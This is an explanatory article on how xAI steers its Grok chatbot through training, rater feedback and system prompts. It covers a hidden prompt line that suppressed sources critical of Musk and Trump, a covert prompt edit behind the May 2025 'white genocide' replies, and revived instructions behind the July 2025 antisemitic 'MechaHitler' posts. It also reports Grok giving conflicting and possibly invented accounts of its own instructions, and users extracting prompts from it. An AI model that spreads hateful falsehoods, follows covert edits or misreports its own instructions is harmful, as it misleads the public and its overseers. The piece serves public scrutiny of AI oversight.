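# Elon Musk, xAI and how Grok's behavior and system prompts are set

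## Musk's stated aim and the means of shaping Grok's answers

Grok is a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company first released Grok that November. People use Grok in its own app, in Tesla cars, and on X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can tag @grok under a post and get a public reply. xAI took over X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The company has since operated as SpaceXAI (from July) and SpaceXSI (from October), though xAI remains the familiar name.

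### A "truth-seeking" AI

In April 2023, before he had a product, Musk told Tucker Carlson in an interview that he would create "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to work out the nature of the universe, as Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* reported. He meant it as an alternative to ChatGPT, which he accused of a liberal bias, according to Fortune (2023). He told Carlson that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, which he had co-founded and whose board he left in 2018, was "training the AI to lie". Gizmodo took him to mean that OpenAI trained it to be politically correct, or "woke". Musk has equated the two himself, in a reply to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that called the danger of training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" deadly. When he presented xAI in July 2023, he promised that it would be "maximally truth-seeking".

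This is a claim about politics joined to a claim about human survival, and one could be right without the other.

There is some evidence for the political claim. Most major chatbots lean left when researchers give them political questions, according to studies that eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* mentions. Companies also seem to have put politeness ahead of accuracy in some cases. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) recalled that Google's and Meta's image tools produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis, apparently after the companies tried to correct for a lack of diversity in their image data. A sceptic may fairly ask whether such companies also distort answers about crime or gender, where distortion would be harder to spot.

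In December 2023, the month Grok became available to X's paying subscribers, the research scientist David Rozado gave it some of the political tests he had earlier given ChatGPT. The two had broadly similar results, moderately left and socially libertarian. Rozado told the Washington Post that this was unsurprising, since both had probably learned from similar internet text. Musk replied that one of Rozado's charts exaggerated the situation, "but we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did.

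Musk also attacked the questionnaire behind the chart, the Political Compass. Business Insider quoted him calling some of its questions "outright ridiculous", including one on whether first-generation immigrants can ever fully integrate. He was right that the test is crude, since it forces respondents to agree or disagree with slogans, but it is equally crude for every chatbot, so the likeness between Grok and ChatGPT still needs explaining. Rozado later gave 24 models eleven tests and again found most of them, including Grok, left of centre, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*.

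Musk explained Grok's left-leaning answers by saying that the internet is "overrun with woke nonsense", The Decoder reported. xAI had every reason to avoid this lean, but Grok acquired it anyway, so a chatbot can develop one without anybody training it to lie. Researchers have pointed to training data with a global outlook and feedback that favours "kind and fair" answers as ordinary causes.

Musk told Carlson that an AI whose goal was to understand the universe would probably not wipe out humanity, since people are "an interesting part of the universe". In its strongest form, the argument is that a powerful system with a narrow goal may treat people as obstacles, whereas curiosity is a broad goal that gives an AI reason to preserve them. Human minds and societies are among the most complicated things known, and destroying them would lose something that later research could not recover. On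 this argument, forcing an AI to be dishonest is also dangerous. Musk's example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Arthur C. Clarke's telling, HAL turns on its crew because its orders to conceal the mission conflict with its duty to report accurately.

The main reply is that wanting to know about people does not entail caring what happens to them. Biologists, for example, find mice interesting and still dissect them. An AI that valued only understanding might keep a few humans for study, or keep good records of them and use the planet for something it could learn more from. Research takes energy and land, which people also need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A defender of the argument would have to show that living,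 flourishing humans are always the most interesting use of the available matter, or else add concern for people as a second goal, in which case that concern, rather than curiosity, would protect them.

"Truth-seeking" also covers two traits, honesty and curiosity. A system can be honest with its users without being curious, and a curious system might deceive the people it studies, as psychologists sometimes do. The changes to Grok described below mostly concern what it tells users about politics and the news, so they are relevant to Musk's first claim but have little to do with his second.

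### What goes into an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. For a reply from Grok one can write the distribution as

p(answer | s, r, u; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts; s is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before a user's message and that steer every answer; r is whatever posts and web pages the system fetched; and u is the user's question with the conversation around it. Ordinary software around the model chooses θ, s and r, and a filter may stop the result on its way out. The speeds here are typical of the industry, not measurements at xAI.

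| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | xAI's engineers | Months | Weights of some old versions, not the data |
| Human feedback | The managers who write the rating rules, and the raters | Weeks to months | Rules that leak |
| System prompt | Staff with access | Minutes to hours | The version xAI has published since May 2025 |
| Fetched posts and pages | Anyone who posts; xAI controls the search | Seconds to minutes | Sources that Grok cites |
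| Surrounding code | xAI's engineers | Hours to days | Very little |
| Output filters | xAI's engineers | Hours to days | A refusal, not the rule behind it |

Developers choose the text a model trains on and can show it some sources more often than others. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, the AI accountability researcher Aaron Snoswell writes that OpenAI gave Wikipedia up to six times the exposure of other datasets when it trained GPT-3. Grok's training data includes posts from X and, indirectly, OpenAI's work. Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to develop Grok. Distillation can pass on the original model's slant as well as its skills, so some of what Musk dislikes in ChatGPT may have reached Grok this way.

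In the next stage, raters score answers to sample questions, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. xAI calls its raters tutors. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, drew on internal documents and accounts from seven current and former employees to show what xAI wanted tutors to reward. The company told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was to avoid certain subjects, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, unless a user raised them. The instructions began with ten principles, including "Be unbiased", "Do not follow popular narratives uncritically" and a rule against impersonating Musk unless prompted to.

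The worked examples are more revealing than the principles because they show xAI applying neutrality differently to different questions. Asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok had said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its impact may differ between groups. xAI marked this as a violation because the "however" weakened what should have stayed "a hard yes". Asked what the US government was doing about the border crisis, Grok had listed official measures. xAI marked that as a violation too, because the answer left out the government's critics and so failed to give different viewpoints equal value. The examples did not all lean right. xAI praised as "a shining example" an answer that called the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestry made a person Black, antiquated and simplistic.

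Four workers told Business Insider that the methods seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one spoke of training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another worker, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to requests for comment. According to the same reporting, a project on "political neutrality" began in late 2024, about a year after Musk promised Rozado's readers immediate action. Whether the same rules still apply is unknown. In June 2026 xAI put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink service, in charge of the Grok training team, which includes hundreds of subject experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

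The system prompt is text given to the model, so an edit to it takes effect without changing the weights or fully updating the model, as Fortune (2025) explained. "A single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond", Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Snoswell noted that in July 2025 xAI was updating Grok's prompts daily. The @grok bot and the Grok app have separate prompts, and developers who pay to use Grok in their own software through the API can run it without xAI's consumer prompt. Prompts have limited power to override what the model learned in training, and The Decoder reported that Grok still leaned left on social topics after xAI's edits that summer.

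Grok can retrieve current posts from X, which are added to the model's input alongside xAI's instructions. Retrieved material is the only layer that third parties can write, and Musk has objected to some of it. Musk Watch reported that after Grok used information from Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group Musk was suing, he told Grok, "Your sourcing is terrible", and promised an update that week.

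The surrounding code and the filters are the hardest to study from outside, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In August 2024, Grok spread a false claim about ballot deadlines. After several US secretaries of state complained, xAI made Grok direct users to vote.gov whenever a question contained election terms. xAI could have done this with a line in the prompt or with a few lines of code that run without calling the model.

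Suppose a city has capped rents, someone posts on X that construction there has fallen by 60 percent, and a reader tags @grok to ask if that is true.

1. The code selects a model and the @grok prompt, copies in the post and runs a search. The search returns a newspaper report that permits fell by 10 percent, and several popular posts repeating the 60.
2. From its training data the model has a general association between rent caps and less construction, plus the tone of years of arguments about it on X.
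3. Feedback has made a flat verdict more probable than a hedge.
4. Suppose the prompt contains an instruction that xAI really used in July 2025, to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Strictly read, it applies to the newspaper's opinions and not to its permit figure. A model may well discount both.
5. The draft reply confirms the 60 percent. A filter checks it for hate speech, finds none, and the code posts it.

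The reader gets a wrong number and cannot tell whether X's users, the prompt or the training caused it. Grok would use a different prompt for the same question in the app. It might have no xAI prompt and no search through the API, so the answer could change even though the model's weights had not.

### Announcements and what was in place

In June 2025 Musk proposed changing Grok's training data, which takes more work than editing a prompt. He said xAI would use its next model, "Grok 3.5 (maybe we should call it 4)", to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and removing mistakes, and would then train Grok again on the new version. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that changing the data in this way would be "fairly expensive" but that she could imagine the company trying. The process could also introduce errors. If Grok "corrects"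 a true statement into a false one, the error goes back into training as fact, and the corpus no longer contains the source that could have been used to catch it.

Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts", by which he meant things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Some replied with Holocaust denial. Czopek found that others claimed that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

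There is no public confirmation that xAI carried out the retraining plan Musk announced. Snoswell wrote in July 2025 that outsiders did not know whether xAI had used the submissions. The release of Grok 4 that month does not settle the question, because Musk planned to have that model do the rewriting and to train a later one on the result. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. The company has therefore certainly had Grok rewrite reference material on a large scale, but publishing that text does not show that xAI has trained a model on it.

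In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from internal company data. "In a way, it will be trained on you," he said, and he asked them to think of themselves as its parents, from whom it would inherit thoughts, ideas and beliefs. The stated purpose was to give future systems human-aligned values, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). This differs from the theory of safety he gave Carlson in 2023, in which good behaviour would follow from curiosity. Drawing on the beliefs of a particular group of people is closer to what critics of that theory say is missing. SpaceX did not specify which data it would use or how it would protect staff privacy. Grok 4.7, released in September, was trained on data from Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX had just acquired, but this does not show that training on staff communications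 has begun.

Grok Bot was already using a Claude model before Musk announced that it would use other companies' models. Grok Bot is an agent product that carries out tasks on a cloud computer and is separate from the @grok account. On 7 October 2026, Musk said that "going forward" Grok Bot would use the best model for each task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Around the start of September, customers were already complaining on Cursor's support forum, in the thread *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, about charges for an earlier Claude model, Opus 5, that they had never selected. A support reply explained that Grok Bot picks its models on the server.

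It is unclear how much of Grok Bot now runs on Claude. An employee said that all Bots ran on Opus 5.5, according to 송 (2026), *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*, a report on the Korean site Wikitree. xAI's help page, *Frequently asked questions*, states that the choice between xAI's models and outside ones can vary by request, and that Grok Bot does not show users which model it used. When Grok Bot uses Claude, Anthropic's training shapes the answer and xAI's tutors have no part in it, but xAI still controls the code that routed the request. The help page treats the Grok chat app as a different product, and Musk's announcement concerned only Grok Bot.

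## The May 2025 "white genocide" replies and the publication of Grok's prompts

### The February precedent

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder (2025) reported that this was among Grok's search instructions. Grok could find an article that said Musk spread false claims and leave it out without any sign to the user.

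Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him blaming an employee for "pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help" without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was "not involved at any point".

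The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside xAI could check it. Babuschkin had just stepped in after Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, so a new employee could easily have thought that the job included preventing another embarrassing answer about the two men. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", since users had read the prompt and complained, and xAI had removed the line. He was right about the users, but inside xAI one person had changed what Grok told the public without a colleague's approval, and another unapproved change followed three months later.

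### 14 May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May, people who tagged the @grok bot on X began getting paragraphs about South Africa that they had not asked for. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered (twice since 2020) and then discussed "white genocide", the claim that there is an effort to exterminate South Africa's white population, particularly its farmers. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes another user who asked Grok to put a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did so, then discussed the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok gave a baseball podcast the shortstop's statistics it had asked for, then added a monologue on attacks against white farmers. NBC DFW reported that CNBC reproduced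 the behaviour from several X accounts, which rules out faked screenshots as the explanation.

Grok's replies were inconsistent about whether the claim was true. Under a video of a kitten playing with a dripping tap, Grok began by calling the claim "highly contentious" and short on credible evidence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In the HBO reply, it took neither side, writing, "I remain skeptical of both narratives, as the truth is complex". *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) records a reply in a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". Whoever caused this got Grok to raise the subject in all sorts of threads but had much less success in making it agree with the claim. Probably the model had learned in training that the claim was false, and a few lines of instructions only partly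 overrode that.

The episode lasted several hours. xAI later said it began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and CNBC reported that users noticed the replies that afternoon. Many of the replies were then deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, so outsiders can no longer count them.

Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had accused the country of a "genocide of white farmers", according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025). The Trump administration had received a first group of white South Africans as refugees the same week Grok posted its replies. Grok had contradicted Musk's politics before, for example on immigration and transgender issues. On Thursday, after the episode was over, it told Nolan and Smith that "no credible evidence" supported the genocide claim and named Musk among the people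 amplifying it.

Grok's Thursday answer was the accurate one. Some farm attacks are brutal, and the Afrikaner lobby group AfriForum cites murder rates on farms and "Kill the Boer" as signs of a racial motive. But genocide means trying to destroy a group as such. Nolan and Smith wrote that police data suggest the attacks affect all racial groups and that most attackers want to steal. They also cited a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil-rights group, which found that white South Africans, roughly 9 percent of the population, were underrepresented among murder victims. In 2025 a South African court called the idea of a white genocide imagined.

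### Grok's account of itself

Reporters asked Grok what had happened, and it gave at least four answers. It told Nolan and Smith that its creators at xAI had directed it to accept the claim. It told CNBC much the same on Wednesday, but by Thursday morning it said it "wasn't programmed" to promote harmful ideologies. Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* reports an answer that attributed the replies to a misalignment in its training data. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* reports one that attributed them to a fine-tuning update, with a technical-sounding detail about over-weighted embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in a model).

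A language model can copy out its current system prompt, which is part of its input, but it has no record of how its developer trained it or changed its prompt. Once xAI had removed the instruction, Grok could no longer copy it and could only guess or repeat what people were posting about the episode. Its answers from Wednesday therefore deserve more weight than those from Thursday, but still not much.

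In an exchange with the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, Grok also produced what it presented as the inserted text. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, reprints an instruction that Grok gave as the cause of its replies, but warns that Grok may have invented it. This version requires Grok to accept the "white genocide" claim as real and reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". It also requires Grok to acknowledge the issue's complexity and stay "skeptical of mainstream narratives" that dismiss the claim.

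This fits the replies well, including the HBO answer's remark about complexity. But a model guessing at the instruction behind the replies would also write something that fits them. It would be much stronger evidence if several users had extracted the same wording in separate conversations, since invented text tends to vary.

### What xAI said and left out

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Then, late on Thursday, it posted that "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", had got round the company's code review, and had violated its "internal policies and core values". This confirmed what most observers already suspected. Two computer scientists had told 404 Media that editing the system prompt is how one would change a bot very fast without caring what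 else it did, and the investor Paul Graham had compared the replies to the bugs that follow a recently applied patch.

xAI promised three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* set out. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from altering a prompt without review. And it would staff a monitoring team around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

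The second promise is hard to assess because xAI already had a review process and never explained how someone evaded it. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company also did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

xAI did not say who had made the change, why, or whether anyone had lost their job. News accounts such as *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* presumed that an employee was responsible, and xAI implied the same when it promised tighter controls on employees. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's statement and a bad experiment as possible explanations.

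Many people suspected Musk because he believed the claim, owned the company, and posted more about South Africa in the aftermath. In February Babuschkin had said outright that Musk was not involved, but xAI's May statement contained no such assurance. This is weak evidence, and the clumsiness of the edit doesn't help identify who made it. Someone trying to persuade X's users would probably not want the subject to come up under unrelated posts, such as a kitten video. The person who made the edit may have been in a hurry, or may have wanted to embarrass Musk.

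### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. It attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), which credited Rolling Stone. Historians base the figure on German records and on population counts from before and after the war, and do not seriously dispute its scale.

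The Decoder suggested that the Holocaust replies might be a side effect of Wednesday's edit, since a chatbot instructed to doubt mainstream accounts of South Africa might start doubting mainstream accounts of other subjects. That may well be right, but xAI had not confirmed the link when The Decoder wrote, and the explanation has two problems. The text that Grok recited directs scepticism at people who dismiss claims about South Africa, so the model would have had to extend that scepticism to a different subject without being told to. Grok had also stopped bringing up South Africa by Thursday. If it wrote the Holocaust replies after xAI had restored the old prompt, the inserted lines were no longer there to cause them, and the old prompt might have contributed.

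### The first published prompts

xAI opened its repository, grok-prompts, on 16 May 2025. The first files covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research mode, the @grok bot and "Grok Explain", which explains posts on X, as Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) listed them. The chat assistant's prompt begins "You are Grok 3 built by xAI" and goes on to Grok's tools, such as analysing X profiles and uploaded files.

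The files are templates with conditions written into them. The line about searching the web is omitted if xAI's software has switched search off, and the lines about remembering past conversations appear only if memory is on. A reader may therefore not be able to tell from the template alone exactly what text Grok received before a particular answer.

heise online judged the published prompts to be essentially technical, with no sign of influence on content. That is a fair description of the tool lists. It does not fit the instruction that Grok is "extremely skeptical", which TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* put at the top of its report, or the accompanying order not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

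The advice is sound on its own, since newspapers and officials do get things wrong, but it applies to only one kind of source. Grok also draws on posts by anonymous X users, and if it relies less on historians but no less on those posts, its answers will drift towards the posts. The risk is greatest where almost all the good evidence comes from mainstream scholarship, as it does for the Holocaust. If the @grok bot had this line in its prompt on 15 May, xAI's ordinary instructions could have contributed to the Holocaust replies without any rogue edit. xAI could have tested this by asking the same model the same questions with and without the line.

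### What publication is good for

In an essay, AI Futures Project argues for making system prompts public because they are easy to abuse. Retraining a model is too slow for an impulsive chief executive, but editing a prompt is quick. If the company has to publish the prompt, the public can see such an edit. AI Futures Project treats the South Africa replies as comical and worries more about less noticeable abuses, such as a later version of Grok that steers people towards pro-Musk opinions without their noticing, or a chatbot that recommends a sponsor's antidepressant to users who say they are sad.

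One objection is that a company could publish one prompt and run another. AI Futures Project replies that regulators, investors and journalists punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence, and that employees who know of a secret prompt could blow the whistle, ideally with legal protection. A company could also train the bias into the model, and publishing the prompt would not reveal it, so AI Futures Project also asks companies to publish their model specs, which set out the values they train a model to have. If a prompt or spec contains dangerous technical detail, the company could black out the passage and say why.

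These are good answers to deliberate fraud by a company, but they are weaker against neglect, because a company that lets its published prompts go out of date hasn't told a lie that a regulator could easily punish.

Outsiders can use the published prompts to date each change, quote the exact wording, compare it with what Grok recites in conversation, and test its effect on the API version. But xAI can also change Grok's answers without changing the prompt. The Decoder described a likely case. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer called Musk and Trump leading sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed since it removed the February line. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment of output probabilities, though different search results could also explain the change. When someone asked for openness about such other controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good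 point".

The repository also does not show the deployed prompt directly. xAI updated it by hand, as the programmer Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* in July 2025, after xAI had blamed a new incident on wording that did not appear in the published history. He urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Without automatic updates, publication would not have exposed the edit of 14 May, because someone secretly changing the live system at 3:15 in the morning would not also post the change to GitHub.

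The February edit came to light because xAI did not stop Grok from revealing its prompt, a separate practice from publishing it. Babuschkin had defended this in a post, since deleted, saying that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". A user who can get the live prompt out of Grok can compare it with the published one to check both.

### The repository in 2026

By November 2025 the published prompts covered Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, Grok Explain and the @grok bot, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). They also included short prefixes that xAI adds to API requests, so developers who don't use the consumer prompt may still be working with xAI's instructions. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described the published prompts as the full text used across the Grok product suite.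 But its list omits the prompts for Grok's personas, one of which included the line "You are a crazy conspiracist." 404 Media found those prompts exposed on Grok's website.

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. It leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and the published prompts do not apply to its API. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable disclosure for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the three Chinese companies on its list.

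xAI last updated grok-prompts on 18 November 2025, going by a listing on the GitHub page of SpaceXAI from September 2026. It had not abandoned GitHub in the meantime. The same listing shows that the company updated the code for X's recommendation algorithm and its coding agent on 10 September. The prompts repository had 66 open issues and 27 proposed edits waiting, which says something about the promise to take public feedback on every change. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project, had already rated its maintainers "inactive" when the last edit was six months old.

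xAI may have kept using the November text during those ten months, but that is hard to believe, because the company was editing its prompts daily in July 2025 and kept releasing models. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September 2026. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems; he did not count xAI.

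The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* assesses whether companies disclose "the actual system prompts used in their deployed AI models", along with version histories and reasons for the design. In 2026, for the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the institute's survey. It is unclear whether xAI has published any prompts since September, or how closely the November 2025 files match Grok's current prompts.

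## The July 2025 antisemitic posts and xAI's explanation

xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for less than two months when the @grok bot began praising Adolf Hitler. The company later blamed a set of instructions, at least one of which had never appeared in its repository.

### From Musk's complaint to the new instructions

In June 2025 Grok wrote on X that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The sequence of events began when Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* noted that Grok was right and that the pattern goes back to at least 2001.

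On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. On 5 July Grok told a user that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, and that critics connected this with progressive content in films, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). When another user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

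On Sunday 6 July xAI added new lines to Grok's published prompt. The May version had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new lines told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, considered this more aggressive than the earlier wording.

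xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results, a less conspicuous change that may have mattered as much. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, pointed out the removal. The AI blogger thezvi quoted him in *No, Grok, No* and added that treating individual X posts as highly trustworthy would explain some of what followed. Together, the edits gave Grok more reason than before to trust anonymous accounts over newspapers.

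### The posts of 8 July

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was the owner of an X account that used the surname Steinberg. It accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods and suggested that her surname was part of a pattern. When asked what it meant, Grok replied that the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and listed a series of stereotypes about Jews.

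The accusation was also false. The account belonged to a troll, and NPR found what appeared to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods. The woman in it seemed unconnected to the account.

Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right social network Gab, drew attention to the replies. Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Czopek recounts that when someone asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota politician.

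Nobody outside xAI can count the posts now, because the company deleted many of them. Members of Congress later wrote that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than a hundred times in an hour. The surviving screenshots are a selection of the worst posts, and thezvi warns that users can hide invisible instructions in a message to Grok, so a screenshot may not show the full input. Any single exchange should therefore be treated with care, but there is little reason to doubt the episode as a whole, since xAI apologised for it.

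That afternoon the bot stopped replying in text and posted only images for a while. In the evening its account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The announcement suggests that any earlier filter was weak or absent. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and that night he launched Grok 4. On the night of 11–12 July, xAI apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported.

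### xAI's technical account

xAI's statement, which the Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces, is far more detailed than the one it issued in May. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input before the model runs. The update brought back "deprecated" instructions, which the company had retired but not deleted, and appended them to what the bot received. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July.

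The list has eleven instructions. One described Grok as a "maximally based" AI ("based" is internet slang for unapologetic about one's opinions). Another required it to mention any news or backstory related to a post. A third forbade links and citations, which is odd because many people use Grok to check facts.

xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one instruction at a time, and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog the same day. xAI described the lines' combined effects, and it is fairly easy to infer how the lines produced them.

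- **Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".** Feedback during training had made insulting replies improbable. This line turned giving offence into something the developer seemed to want. In a thread about a Jewish surname, the reply most offensive to the "politically correct" is an antisemitic one.
- **Grok was to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them.** Under a joke, this produces a joke. Under a neo-Nazi's post, the tone to reflect is a neo-Nazi's.
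- **Grok was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already contained.** The first half moved Grok away from the neutral manner of an assistant. The second half meant that it could not simply restate an insinuation, so it had to add something, and the obvious thing to add was the next step in the same direction.

The effects could also build up within a thread. Each reply from Grok became part of the context for its next one, so once it had written a remark about surnames, the tone it was told to match was partly its own. The Steinberg thread fits this well. It went from a hint to stereotypes, then to Hitler, and then to camps, with users asking for a little more at each stage.

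Several days before xAI's statement, thezvi discussed a reply in which Grok described MechaHitler as "engineered for maximum based output". The wording is close to "maximally based", a phrase xAI had not yet disclosed, which is some evidence for xAI's account. X users often say "based", so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the revived text was in the model's context.

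The company did not publish the ablation results, so outsiders do not know how many threads it tested, how often the hateful replies appeared with all eleven lines included, or how far the rate fell when it removed each line. The three lines may have been harmful only in combination, in which case removing any one of them would have seemed to solve the problem.

xAI also described its normal safeguards. Before it connects a new model to the bot, it tests the model alone, then tests the complete system, including the bot's special prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. Either the 7 July update went through such tests and they missed the problem, or a change to the surrounding code could reach the public without them. The statement does not settle which, though xAI did promise additional checks before release.

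The timeline also reflects poorly on the round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI had promised in May. xAI says its staff noticed the bad replies in the morning and shut the bot down at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later.

### Published and deployed instructions

Much of the coverage ran together two sets of instructions that had different histories.

| | The "politically incorrect" line | The revived instructions |
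|---|---|---|
| Main wording | Do not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Do not fear offending the politically correct; match the post's tone; reply like a human |
| Public repository | Added 6 July, removed 8 July, restored 15 July | The line on giving offence is missing from the published history |
| Known time in use | From about 6 July | 11 p.m. on 7 July to 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, Pacific time |
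| Blamed by xAI on 12 July | No | Yes, three of the eleven lines |

On 8 July, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line but kept the one about media bias, eWeek noted. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that xAI gave Grok new instructions on 11 July not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and restored the "politically incorrect" line on 15 July. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that line in the published prompt for Grok 4, next to instructions meant to stop the model from consulting Musk's opinions. xAI had not blamed the line for the posts, so restoring it is consistent with the company's diagnosis.

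Willison discovered the mismatch when he searched the repository's history for the line about offending the politically correct and found that it had never been there. This may have an innocent explanation, since the public history begins on 16 May and xAI may have retired the line before then. But the revived set also contained the "extremely skeptical" line from the first published prompts, so at least part of it seems to date from around May. xAI has not said when it last used the rest.

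Even if the cause was accidental, as xAI said, the company did not keep its May promise to publish Grok's system prompts. For 16 hours Grok ran on instructions that the public could not see, and xAI said those instructions caused the antisemitic posts.

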